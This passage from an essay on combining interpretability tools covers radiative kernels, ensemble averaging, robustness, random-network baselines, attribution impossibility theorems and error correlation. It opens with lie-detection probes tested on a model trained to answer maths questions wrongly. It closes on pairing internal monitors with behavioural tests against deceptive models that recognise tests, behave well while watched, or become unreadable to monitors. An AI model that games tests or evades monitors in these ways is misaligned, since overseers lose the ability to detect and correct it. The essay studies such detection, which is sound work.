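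All three failed on the last behaviour, and so did the other kinds of probe, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.64. Averaging detectors that all miss the same lies would probably not help much. Changing the transcript did help. When it included an earlier maths question with the model's own answer, the axial probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as evidence that, without the example, the model may not represent itself as having the goal. If they are right, part of the apparent error comes from the label "lie", and no combination of detectors could remove it.

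## What climate science learned from comparing radiative kernels

Climate scientists also measure one quantity with several imperfect tools. Many use radiative kernels to estimate how strongly water vapour, ice and other parts of the climate amplify or dampen global warming. A kernel is a precomputed estimate of how much the planet's radiation balance changes when one of these parts changes. Different research groups have published at least 11 sets of kernels. These sets agree with each other much better than most interpretability tools do, but the published figures contain no evidence that their average is more accurate than the best single set.

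### A kernel is a gradient

When carbon dioxide warms the planet, the air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker surfaces, which absorb more sunlight. Each change alters the radiation balance at the top of the atmosphere, which is the sunlight the planet absorbs minus the heat it radiates into space. A feedback is the resulting change in this balance per degree of global warming, in watts per square metre per kelvin (W/m²/K), and a positive feedback amplifies the warming.

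A radiative kernel gives the change in the balance for a small change in one variable, such as one degree of warming in a single layer of air. Pendergrass (2016), in *Radiative kernels from climate models*, describes it as essentially a partial derivative. To estimate the effect of a simulated climate change, a researcher multiplies each kernel *K*ᵢ by the change Δ*x*ᵢ in its variable and adds up the products:

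estimated change in the balance = Σ *K*ᵢΔ*x*ᵢ.

*Quantifying Climate Feedbacks Using Radiative Kernels* (Soden, Held and colleagues, 2008) built kernels by running a climate model's radiation code eight times a day for one simulated year. It then repeated the calculations 50 times, each time changing the temperature or humidity in one of the model's 24 layers, the surface temperature, or the surface albedo (the share of sunlight the surface reflects). Averaged globally, 1 K of uniform warming lowered the radiation balance by 3.25 W/m², the accompanying increase in water vapour raised it by 1.40, and a fall in albedo of one percentage point raised it by 1.39. If the planet warms by 2 K everywhere and the albedo falls by 0.3 percentage points, the estimated change in the balance, not counting clouds, is 2 × (−3.25) + 2 × 1.40 + 0.3 × 1.39 = −3.28 W/m².

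Attribution patching does the same calculation as the radiative kernel method, with activations in place of climate variables and the network's output in place of the radiation balance. *Nonlocal, Pattern-aware Response and Feedback Framework for Regional Climate Change* (2024) traces the kernel to a Taylor series. Both methods keep only the first-order term of such a series, so they are inaccurate where the response is nonlinear.

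A researcher can check the estimate because the climate model also simulates the total change in the balance, Δ*R*. Part of that total, Δ*F*, is the direct effect of the added carbon dioxide. The residual is

*r* = Δ*R* − Δ*F* − Σ *K*ᵢΔ*x*ᵢ,

and the closure test asks whether it is close to zero. This corresponds to the requirement that attributions add up to the change in a network's output, which exact Integrated Gradients scores always meet and attribution patching scores generally do not.

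The effects of clouds are too nonlinear for an ordinary kernel, so one common method assigns to clouds whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The terms then always add up to the total, so the test can't detect errors. Researchers therefore apply the test to clear-sky radiation, which climate models calculate separately as if there were no clouds.

Even in clear skies, a small residual doesn't guarantee that the individual parts are right. *Radiative sensitivity quantified by a new set of radiation flux kernels* (Huang and Huang, 2023) compared two kernels for radiation at the Earth's surface. The kernels agreed well on the combined effect of air and surface temperature, but one attributed much less of it to the air than the other.

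Before kernels, researchers mostly swapped variables between two simulations, much as activation patching swaps activations between two prompts. For example, they put the water vapour from a warm simulation into a cooler one and recalculated the radiation. This breaks the link between clouds and humid air, which makes the water-vapour feedback look too strong, while the opposite swap makes it look too weak. Soden and colleagues got 2.12 W/m²/K from one swap and 1.78 from the other, and the average, 1.95, was close to the kernel estimate of 2.01. Averaging is unusually well justified here because theory predicts that the two errors have opposite signs.

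### How far the kernels differ

Soden and colleagues compared kernels from three climate models. The temperature and water-vapour kernels, summed over height and averaged along each line of latitude, agreed to within about 10%, except at high southern latitudes, where they differed by up to about 30%. The global averages agreed to within roughly 5%, although the albedo kernels differed more.

Janoski, Mitevski and colleagues (2025), in *ClimKern v1.2*, collected 11 sets of kernels and applied them all to the same simulation of doubled carbon dioxide, so any difference in the results comes from the kernels. The table shows the global averages in W/m²/K. The Planck feedback is the extra heat the planet would radiate if the air at every height warmed as much as the surface, and the lapse-rate feedback corrects for how the warming actually varies with height. Longwave radiation is heat, and shortwave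 is sunlight.

| Feedback | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planck | −3.35 | −2.99 | −3.13 | 0.09 |
| Lapse rate | −0.43 | −0.37 | −0.40 | 0.02 |
| Water vapour | 1.34 | 1.59 | 1.48 | 0.07 |
| Surface albedo | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Clouds, longwave | −0.07 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Clouds, shortwave | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.07 |

The standard deviation across kernels is 3% of the mean for the Planck feedback but 18% for albedo, and the kernels disagree even on the sign of the longwave cloud feedback. The disagreement is larger in some regions. North of 70°N, the albedo feedback averages 4.2 W/m²/K and the kernels differ by 2.8 W/m²/K. An error in one feedback can also affect another. The kernel with the lowest albedo feedback, CAM3, has the highest shortwave cloud feedback, probably because the cloud feedback calculation uses the albedo estimate.

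A choice that affects every kernel can matter as much as the choice of kernel. Janoski and colleagues calculated the water-vapour feedback in four ways, which differ in whether they use the logarithm of humidity, an approximation to it, or humidity itself. Across the four methods, the average over the 11 kernels ranged from 1.41 to 1.67, about as wide as the range between the kernels in the table. Averaging all 11 kernels using only one of these methods would not reduce that method's error.

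Huang and Huang applied seven sets of kernels to simulations of quadrupled carbon dioxide from six climate models. The residuals were generally at most 10% of the total feedback, whichever kernel they used. The total feedback varied much less among kernels (a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.08 W/m²/K for a given climate model) than among climate models (nearly 0.3 W/m²/K). The choice of kernel matters even less for comparisons between climate models, because each kernel's offset is nearly constant and largely cancels when one model's feedback is subtracted from another's. For example, the CAM3 kernel gave a total 0.09 to 0.11 W/m²/K above the kernel average for all six models.

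The choice of kernel matters much more for low clouds over the ocean. In *Meteorological Drivers of the Low-Cloud Radiative Feedback Pattern Effect and its Uncertainty*, Tam, Myers and colleagues used kernels that give the sensitivity of the clouds' radiative effect to local conditions, such as sea surface temperature and the stability of the lower atmosphere. The observational kernels come from regressions on satellite data, not from a radiation code. In simulations driven by observed sea temperatures, the estimated feedback ranged from about −1 W/m²/K with kernels from the MODIS satellite product to about −0.25 W/m²/K with kernels from another product, PATMOS-x.

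The midpoint of those two estimates is about −0.6, and no direct measurement shows whether it is more accurate than either. Tam and colleagues also found that climate models disagree about the low-cloud feedback mainly because their clouds differ in sensitivity to local conditions. Differences in the simulated changes in those conditions usually contribute much less. The opposite holds for radiative kernels, which differ much less than the simulated climate changes do.

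### Whether the average kernel beats the best one

Janoski and colleagues suggest averaging the results from several kernels. They argue that this may dilute the benefit of the better kernels but may also make the results less sensitive to any one kernel's biases. They leave the comparison between the mean kernel and single kernels to future work, and no later study appears to have published one, though existing closure tests allow a partial comparison.

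The residual is linear in the kernels, so averaging the kernels averages their residuals. If three kernels have residuals of +8%, −6% and +4% of the total feedback, their average has a residual of +2%, which is smaller than that of any single kernel. If the residuals are +8%, +6% and +4%, the average has a residual of +6%, which is larger than the best kernel's +4%. In both cases the average does at least as well as the typical kernel, as follows from the ambiguity decomposition.

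The supplement by Janoski (2025) lists the clear-sky residual of each of the 11 kernels, in W/m²/K, for four ways of calculating the water-vapour feedback. The methods differ in how they treat the change in humidity and the factor that scales the kernel. The third and fourth columns use absolute values.

| Humidity change and scaling factor | Range of residuals | Smallest residual | Typical residual | Residual of the mean kernel |
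|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm for both | −0.01 to 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Logarithm, then approximation | 0.08 to 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Approximation for both | −0.25 to 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| Humidity itself for both | −0.23 to 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.08 | −0.06 |

Five or six of the 11 kernels had smaller residuals than the mean kernel, depending on the method. In the first two rows, the mean kernel was no better than the typical kernel, because all or nearly all the residuals were positive and averaging cancelled little of the error.

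The kernel with the smallest residual may not be the most accurate, though. The BMRC kernel, from an Australian model, had the smallest residual in the first row and the largest in the third. Switching between those two methods lowers every residual by roughly the same amount, so the kernel with the smallest residual is the one whose own error happens to offset an error that all the kernels share. With 11 kernels, at least one residual is likely to be close to zero by chance.

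Testing on several climate models makes a chance result less likely. The supplement by Huang and Huang gives the total feedback for each kernel and climate model, and the average residual over the kernels, which together are enough to calculate each kernel's residual. Over the six climate models, the mean kernel had a root mean squared residual of 0.09 W/m²/K, which was lower than the typical kernel's 0.11 but higher than the 0.06 to 0.07 of the best three.

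A user would have to choose the kernel before seeing the result. Choosing the kernel with the smallest residuals on five of the climate models and applying it to the sixth, with each model left out in turn, gives a root mean squared residual of about 0.08. The difference between 0.08 and 0.09 means little with only six climate models and published values rounded to two decimals, but these figures give no reason to prefer the average to a kernel chosen by a closure test.

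The closure test is more useful for finding a faulty kernel than for ranking good ones. For radiation at the Earth's surface, the kernel from the British HadGEM3 model left a residual of about 3 W/m²/K, while the magnitude of the other four kernels' average residual never exceeded 0.24 in any climate model. Huang and Huang suspect that the HadGEM3 kernel's creators mishandled the lowest atmospheric layer, and excluded this kernel from their average. Including it would have raised the average's residual to 0.37–0.72, depending on the climate model.

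### Kernels with common ancestors

Several of the 11 kernel sets are related. CAM3 and CAM5 come from successive versions of one American atmosphere model, and HadGEM2 and HadGEM3 from successive versions of a British one. ERA5 and ECMWF-RRTM use the same radiation code and two generations of the same European reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations. The two satellite-based sets also take some of their data from reanalyses.

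Some related kernels give similar results. The ERA5 and ECMWF-RRTM kernels differ by no more than 0.03 W/m²/K on any of the six feedbacks in ClimKern, so the second adds almost nothing to an average that contains the first. But the CAM3 and CAM5 kernels give albedo feedbacks of 0.32 and 0.54 W/m²/K, a difference that covers nearly the full range of the 11 kernels, so a shared name is a poor guide to which kernels to group together.

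Soden and colleagues separated the effect of the radiation code from that of the simulated climate by computing the Australian model's kernels with an old and a new code but the same climate. The albedo kernel was 1.56 W/m² per percentage point with the old code and 1.61 with the new one, compared with 1.39 and 1.35 for the other two climate models. The Australian values are probably similar because both calculations use the same clouds, which hide part of the surface. The longwave water-vapour kernel depended more on the code, rising from 1.25 to 1.35 W/m²/K. Two kernels may therefore share errors for one feedback but not for another.

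Kernels can also share an error without an obvious common source. Kramer and Soden (2017), in *A Multi-Kernel Analysis of Radiative Feedbacks and Forcings on the Hydrological Cycle*, found that most of the kernels they examined show an unexpected change in downward heat radiation from the atmosphere when only the surface warms. According to Huang and Huang, warming the surface alone should affect only upward radiation, and some kernels mix the surface with the lowest layer of air.

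All kernels also share the assumption that the response is linear. Across the six climate models in Huang and Huang, the residuals of the ERA5 and GFDL kernels correlate at about 0.97, although the two kernels use different radiation codes and data. This correlation may come partly from nonlinear effects that no kernel captures and partly from errors in the estimated effect of carbon dioxide, which is the same for every kernel. Averaging the kernels can cancel their constant offsets, but it removes almost none of the variation they share across climate models.

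### Averages of whole climate models

Averaging has a better record with entire climate models. When researchers compare maps of, for example, mean temperature with observations, the average of all the models' maps often has a lower mean squared error than any single model's map. Rougier (2016) explains in *Ensemble Averaging and Mean Squared Error* that the average beats the best model if the models are about equally good overall and their errors in particular places are large compared with the differences in their overall biases.

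Suppose 20 climate models each have temperature errors with a standard deviation of 2°C across thousands of grid cells, no overall bias, and an error correlation of 0.5 between any two models. In a single cell, one of the 20 will often be almost exactly right by chance, so the average of the models will seldom beat them all. Over the whole map, these chance successes average out, and every model has a mean squared error close to 4. The average of the models has a mean squared error of 4 × (0.5 + 0.5/20) = 2.1, about half that of any single model.

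The global closure test in ClimKern gives one number per kernel, so a single kernel can beat the average of the kernels by luck. When kernels are compared across a map of thousands of cells, the average tends to score better. An attribution heatmap also has thousands of pixels, but averaging methods can still do worse than using the best one if that method is much better than the others, as the plain averages in Decker and colleagues' tests illustrate.

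The correlation of 0.5 in the example has a theoretical basis. Annan and Hargreaves (2011), in *Understanding the CMIP3 Multimodel Ensemble*, treat the real climate as one more draw from the distribution that produced the models. Suppose the models and the real climate each deviate independently from a common centre, with variance *σ*². A model's error is its own deviation minus the real climate's, so its mean squared error is 2*σ*². The average of *m* models has a mean squared error of *σ*²(1 + 1/*m*), because averaging cancels the models' deviations but not the real climate's. With many models, averaging reduces the typical size of the error by about 29%.

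Every model's error includes the real climate's deviation, so the errors of any two models correlate at 0.5 even if the models share no code. This keeps the effective number of independent models from ever exceeding two. The average of the models can still have a smaller error than every individual model, because that depends more on the models being similar in quality than on a large effective number.

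Shared code raises the correlation further. *Climate Model Genealogy* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) grouped climate models by the similarity of their simulated climates. Most models strongly resembled their predecessors, and some resembled models from other institutions that shared ideas or code with them. A collection of models therefore contains less independent evidence than its size suggests, and a plain average gives too much weight to large families of related models, as in the earlier example with three gradient methods.

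Counting related models requires a definition of independence. In *On the Meaning of Independence in Climate Science*, Annan and Hargreaves (2017) propose the statistical definition, in which two models are independent if the output of one doesn't help to predict the output of the other, given what the researcher already knows. Shared code is then a reason to suspect dependence but doesn't prove it, which is consistent with the mixed evidence on related kernels.

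### Where the comparison with interpretability fails

Researchers can compare each climate model, and the average of all models, with measured temperatures and rainfall, at least for the present climate. They cannot observe the feedbacks directly, but they can test a kernel against known physics. The most accurate radiation codes calculate absorption line by line across the spectrum and are too slow for routine use. Soden and colleagues cite a clear-sky comparison in which the code behind one of their kernels differed from a line-by-line calculation by less than 1% for changes in water vapour and less than 5% for changes in temperature.

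In interpretability, exact patching can similarly check the estimated effects of single components. But no established theory predicts which components of a trained network should matter for a task, so researchers can't reject an attribution on theoretical grounds. Huang and Huang could use physics to question a kernel in which warming the surface changed the radiation from above.

Radiative kernels also differ less in what they estimate than attribution methods do. Every kernel for water vapour estimates the same kind of derivative, and researchers can convert them all to the same units. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients each define a feature's contribution differently.

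The sensitivity in a kernel depends on the climate in which it is measured, so kernels are not all estimates of a single true value. Huang and Huang calculated kernels for several years and found that during the El Niño of 2015, when the central Pacific was warmer and cloudier, the sensitivity to surface temperature there was about a third lower than in the five-year average. Two kernels that differ this much may both be right, each for its own year. A kernel from the climate model under study may therefore suit that model better than an average over all kernels. The simulation that Janoski and colleagues tested uses CAM5 as its atmosphere, and in their preferred calculation the CAM3 and CAM5 kernels had the second- and fourth-smallest residuals.

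Interpretability researchers can run the same network as often as they like, change any part of it and record the exact effect on the output. Climate scientists can do this with their models but not with the Earth, and they must wait decades to learn how accurate the average of today's projections is.

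## Why agreement between tools is not proof, and how to check it

When several tools single out the same component or feature, users tend to trust the result more than they would trust one tool. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Several tools give the same answer.
2. They would be unlikely to give the same answer if it were wrong.
3. The answer is therefore probably right.

A user can check step 1 by looking at the readings. Step 2 is an assumption about the tools' errors, and it fails if the tools tend to make the same mistakes.

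### How much agreement should count

Suppose 10% of a model's components matter for some task, and each tool flags 80% of those that matter and 20% of those that don't. Before any test, the odds that a given component matters are 1 to 9. A flag is four times as likely if the component matters (0.8/0.2, the likelihood ratio), so one flag raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%.

If three such tools err independently and all flag the component, the ratios multiply to 64. The odds become 64 to 9, a probability of 88%. If the three tools always give the same reading, the second and third flags add no evidence and the probability stays at 31%.

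Most sets of tools are somewhere in between. Suppose 5% of the irrelevant components have some property, such as an unusually large activation, that makes every tool flag them. Otherwise the tools err independently, and each still flags 20% of the irrelevant components overall. The table shows the probability that a component matters when every tool flags it.

| Tools, all flagging | Independent errors | Some shared false alarms | Identical tools |
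|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 64% | 49% | 31% |
| 3 | 88% | 51% | 31% |
| 5 | 99% | 42% | 31% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 19% | 31% |

When the tools share false alarms, a flag from all ten is weaker evidence that a component matters than a flag from one. Each tool misses a fifth of the components that matter, so all ten would flag such a component only 11% of the time. When all ten do flag a component, the more likely explanation is that it has the misleading property.

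Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, state that for the ratios to multiply, the pieces of evidence must be independent of each other both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. When this condition holds and each piece supports the hypothesis, all of them together support it more than any one does. Stegenga and Menon add that researchers often cannot tell whether the condition holds.

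### Agreement in other sciences

Philosophers of science call a result robust when several different methods support it. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes a long tradition of using several methods to "triangulate" on a phenomenon, and requires the methods to be at least partly independent. The standard successful example is the evidence for molecules. Experiments on Brownian motion, X-ray diffraction, electrochemistry and other phenomena gave consistent values for Avogadro's number, which would be a strange coincidence if molecules did not exist.

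Stegenga and Menon also describe a case where agreement between methods misled scientists. In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with both electron and light microscopes, after fixing the bacteria in several ways. Most scientists now regard it as an artefact. The methods looked different but shared a technique for preparing the samples. In interpretability, a shared set of prompts, baseline input or linear approximation could also make different methods agree on an artefact.

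However, methods that share a step can still reach the right conclusion. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty presented six kinds of evidence that DNA carries hereditary traits between bacteria. Critics objected that all six came from the same purified substance, which might have contained traces of protein. This was a fair objection, even though DNA does carry the traits.

Using methods with nothing in common is not always enough either, because two results that each support a hypothesis can together count against it. In an invented example from Stegenga and Menon, half the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla. The killer left a blond hair and some type A blood, which are analyzed by methods that share no equipment or theory. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% of the others for each trait, so either clue alone raises the probability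 that the killer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower that probability to 33%. Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived and don't claim that such cases are common.

In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, Stegenga (2009) raises the more practical objection that methods usually disagree, and that an argument from agreement gives no guidance when they do. He adds that scientists lack systematic ways to combine different kinds of evidence. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) responds with examples from clinical research.

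For interpretability, the criticism is partly right. The weighting formulas are a systematic way to combine conflicting readings if the tools estimate the same quantity in the same units, as the versions of attribution patching do, and the user has labelled cases. They don't help when a probe detects a property but patching shows no effect, because the two methods measure different things.

### Significant findings in a random network

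In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had run a very large number of statistical tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some came out positive by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, repeated the idea with BERT, a language model. They replaced all its weights with random numbers, so that it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They then looked for signs of whether each review was positive or negative, using two methods:

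- They computed the main directions in which the activations varied and tested whether each one correlated with the review's sentiment. Several did, at the usual 5% significance level.
- They trained a simple probe on each layer. The probes predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences they were not trained on.

The two methods therefore agreed on a finding in a network that had never learned anything about sentiment. Chance may explain some of the correlations, but probably not the probes' success. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which activations go with words like "awful". If so, the activations do contain information about sentiment, as both methods indicated, and more methods of the same kind would indicate it too. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

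The experiment covers only these two methods. Méloux and colleagues cite earlier studies of other methods, which found plausible-looking saliency maps, circuits and interpretable features in randomised networks.

Their remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. Let *T* be the result for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and let *B* be the number of randomised copies. The p-value is

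*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least *T*) / (*B* + 1).

They tested this with 20 randomised copies. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat random guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on the randomised copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies. In a third test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small language model, Pythia-160M. The randomised copies in this test kept the trained word embeddings, but probes on the trained model's final layers still did significantly better.

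With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. A layer passes at the 5% level only if it beats every copy, so the negative result for sentiment is weak evidence that training made no difference. The later layers did pull further ahead of the random average. Testing many layers also makes it more likely that one passes by chance, which was the original problem with the salmon. The simplest correction for 12 layers divides the 5% threshold by 12, which requires at least 239 copies.

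Passing the test shows that a finding depends on what the network learned, which Méloux and colleagues call a very low bar. They see a deeper problem, which is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. For example, if either of two pathways is enough to produce an answer, a circuit containing either one alone passes the usual checks. If two tools both find the first pathway, their agreement doesn't show that the second is unimportant.

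A user who combines tools should run the whole combination on the randomised copies, since its score there may be higher than any single tool's. Agreement on a randomised copy is not always an error, because the copy's components still affect its output and two tools may both measure those effects correctly.

### An impossibility theorem that also covers averages

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit for attribution methods that have two properties:

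- A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline.
- A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

Integrated Gradients has both properties under mild conditions, and so does the usual interventional version of SHAP. The theorem applies to questions about how the model behaves near the input, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score.

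Two models that each take a single feature, *x*, show the problem. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Model A outputs *x*. Model B's output rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1.1 at *x* = 0.9, then falls, passing through 1 at *x* = 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But raising *x* slightly above 1 increases A's output and decreases B's, so a user can't tell from the score which way the output will move.

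The theorem generalises this example. It requires a baseline that lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question, and a class of models flexible enough to include such bent lines, as ordinary neural networks are. For any two kinds of behaviour near the input, some pair of models then shows one kind each but has the same attribution. Any rule that relies on the attribution alone therefore has a worst-case performance no better than guessing:

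share of true positives + share of true negatives ≤ 1,

where each share is the lowest over all the models in question.

Bilodeau and colleagues don't discuss averages of methods, but a short derivation extends the theorem to them. Take several complete and linear methods with the same baseline, and weights that sum to one. Each method's scores add up to the same total, so the weighted average's scores do too, and the average is complete. Now take a model that is a sum of one-feature functions *f*ⱼ. Linearity and completeness together fix the score of feature *j*:

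score of *j* = *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) − average of *f*ⱼ over the baseline.

This formula does not depend on the method, so all the methods return identical scores on such a model. Their average returns the same scores, so it is also linear and the theorem applies to it.

Choosing new weights for each prediction doesn't help. The models in the proof are all sums of one-feature functions, so the methods agree on them exactly, and any weights that sum to one, even negative ones, give the same result. If the methods use different baselines, an average with fixed non-negative weights behaves on these models like one method whose baseline is a weighted mixture of the originals, so the theorem usually covers this case too.

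SHAP and Integrated Gradients can therefore agree perfectly and still leave the user unable to tell what a small change would do. The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME, because they are not complete and linear, and it generally doesn't apply to averages that include them. Decker and colleagues' combinations contain such tools, so the theorem doesn't prove that these combinations fail, though they still could.

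A worst-case theorem is also weak evidence about typical networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output is sensitive to the feature at all. They found the correct answers by changing the feature in small steps and running the model each time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images all five methods were close to guessing.

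The paper's suggested alternative is the procedure that gave the correct answers, which is to define the question precisely and query the model directly. Suppose a user wants to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%, and assume that the output never changes faster than the feature. By the paper's formula, five random queries detect such sensitivity over 90% of the time for one feature, with no false alarms. Ten features changed together require roughly 20,000 queries.

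*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, even if it comes from an ensemble.

### Measuring errors and their correlation

The most direct way to learn whether tools share errors is to test them on models whose circuits are known. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 such models, all small transformers. For 85 of them, a compiler called Tracr first turned short programs into transformers, and the researchers then trained new networks to do the same computation in the same components. The last model does a simplified version of the task of completing a sentence with the right name.

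To measure error correlation, a user runs two tools on such a model and marks each edge that a tool classifies wrongly. Suppose each tool is wrong on 100 of 1,000 edges. Independent errors would coincide on about 10 edges. If they coincide on 55, the correlation is

(0.055 − 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5.

This does not assume that the tools are independent, but it does assume that they err in the same way on the user's models as on the planted ones. That is uncertain, because the planted models are tiny. The one for the names task has six layers with four attention heads each, and its training forced the computation into chosen components, which ordinary training does not do.

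Held-out interventions avoid this problem by using the real model. The user picks some components at random, measures their effects by exact patching, and subtracts these from each tool's estimates. The resulting errors give the biases, variances and correlations used in the weighting formulas. The user then tests whether the combination beats the best tool on components or prompts set aside for this purpose. The sample must be random because checking only the components that every tool ranks highly would exaggerate the shared error. Those components often rank highly partly because the tools overestimated them.

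Correlation estimates are also less precise when they come from fewer cases. If the true correlation is 0.5, the margin of error is about 0.15 either way with 100 independent cases and about 0.27 with 30. Components in the same model are not fully independent, so the real margins are probably wider.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Some statistical methods estimate each tool's accuracy without using known correct answers. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate doctors' error rates from their assessments of the same patients. The method assumes that, among patients with the same true condition, one doctor's mistake does not make another's more likely.

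Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014) work from the rates at which classifiers agree. Suppose three probes classify statements as true or false, with error rates *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃. Two probes agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the agreement rate *a*₁₂ satisfies

2*a*₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₂),

and the other two pairs give similar equations. Three equations are enough to find three error rates. For example, if the probes agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the statements, then

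(1 − 2*e*₁)² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64,

so the first probe's error rate is 10%. The same calculation gives 20% and 30% for the others. Error rates of 90%, 80% and 70% would fit equally well, so the user must also assume that the probes are better than chance.

The result can be badly wrong if the errors are not independent. Suppose probe A is wrong on 10% of statements, while B and C are each wrong on 30% and always agree with each other. A agrees with each of them on 66% of statements. The formula then gives error rates of 34% for A and zero for B and C. It ranks the best probe last, and weights based on these estimates would favour B and C.

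Platanios and colleagues also have a version that allows some dependence between the tools' errors. It selects the error rates that fit the observed agreement with the least dependence. This still fails if the errors are strongly dependent, because tools that share mistakes can agree as often as accurate ones.

Numerical readings have the same limitation. If three tools have independent errors with variances *s*₁², *s*₂² and *s*₃², the difference between the first two readings has variance *V*₁₂ = *s*₁² + *s*₂². Combining the three pairs gives

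*s*₁² = (*V*₁₂ + *V*₁₃ − *V*₂₃) / 2.

But suppose each tool's error has a shared part with variance 3 and a part of its own with variance 1. The shared part cancels in every difference between tools, so the formula gives an error variance of 1 instead of 4, and the user would think the error has half its true standard deviation.

These estimators are most useful alongside a few labelled cases. If the estimated error rates are much lower than those on the labelled cases, the tools probably share errors.

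### How tuning can raise a score and increase the error

Weights tuned to a faithfulness metric are only as good as the metric.

Suppose an object in an image truly contributes 10 to the model's output. The metric measures this by blurring the object, but the blur itself also disrupts the model, and the output falls by 13. Two tools score the object at 9 and 14. Their average is 11.5, which is 1.5 away from both the true value and the metric's target. Weighting the scores by 0.2 and 0.8 instead gives 13. The squared error against the metric's target falls from 2.25 to zero, while the squared error against the true value rises from 2.25 to 9.

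Tuning to the same flawed metric can also help. If the object's true score is 10 and the tools score it at 2 and 30, their plain average is 16, with a squared error of 36. Tuning the weights to match the metric's target of 13 reduces the squared error to 9. As a rough rule, tuning is worthwhile when the metric's own error is smaller than that of the plain average. Once the combination reaches the metric's target, further tuning can't remove the remaining error.

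A user can test the metric on models with planted circuits by checking whether combinations with better scores also find more of the correct edges. EAP-IG-inputs was the best baseline by CPR but scored low on InterpBench, which hints that a method can score well on a metric and still miss correct edges, although the two tests used different models. Checking the tuned combination on a different metric, as Decker and colleagues did, is a weaker test, but it works on any model.

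### Mixing interpretability with behavioural evidence

The tools discussed so far all examine or explain one model's computation. Some AI safety researchers want to combine them with behavioural evidence, such as a model's answers, its written reasoning and its actions in staged tests. A deceptive model could say whatever its evaluators want to hear, but disguising its internal computations would probably be harder. Few researchers now expect either kind of evidence to be highly reliable alone. The more modest argument for combining them is that even a weak interpretability tool adds information if its errors are largely uncorrelated with those of behavioural tests.

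How much a second monitor adds depends on how strongly its errors correlate with the first's. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, and an alarm from either one is enough to stop the action. Together they miss 1% of harmful actions if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones.

| Correlation between misses | Harmful actions that both monitors miss |
|---|---|
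| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% |

The second monitor reduces misses tenfold if the errors are independent, but by less than half if their correlation is 0.5. It also adds its own false alarms.

The results for Anthropic's probe and text classifier hint at a lower correlation but don't establish it, because the researchers compared scores, not errors.

We also have reason to expect different tools to share errors. A model that recognises a test may behave well throughout it, so a probe reading its activations during the test would have little bad behaviour to detect. If a model doesn't represent a false statement as false, both its answers and its activations may suggest honesty, as may have happened with the model trained to answer maths questions wrongly. A capable model might also learn to organise its computations in ways that existing tools can't read, especially if developers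 train it against those tools.

To measure the correlation, researchers run both monitors on cases known to be harmful and count how many both miss. If each monitor misses 10% of cases, both would miss about one case in 100 if their errors were independent, and five or six if the correlation were 0.5. Chance alone can produce a difference of a few cases, so several hundred cases would be better. They should include attempts to evade both monitors at once, because monitors that fail separately on ordinary cases may fail together when someone is trying to fool them.
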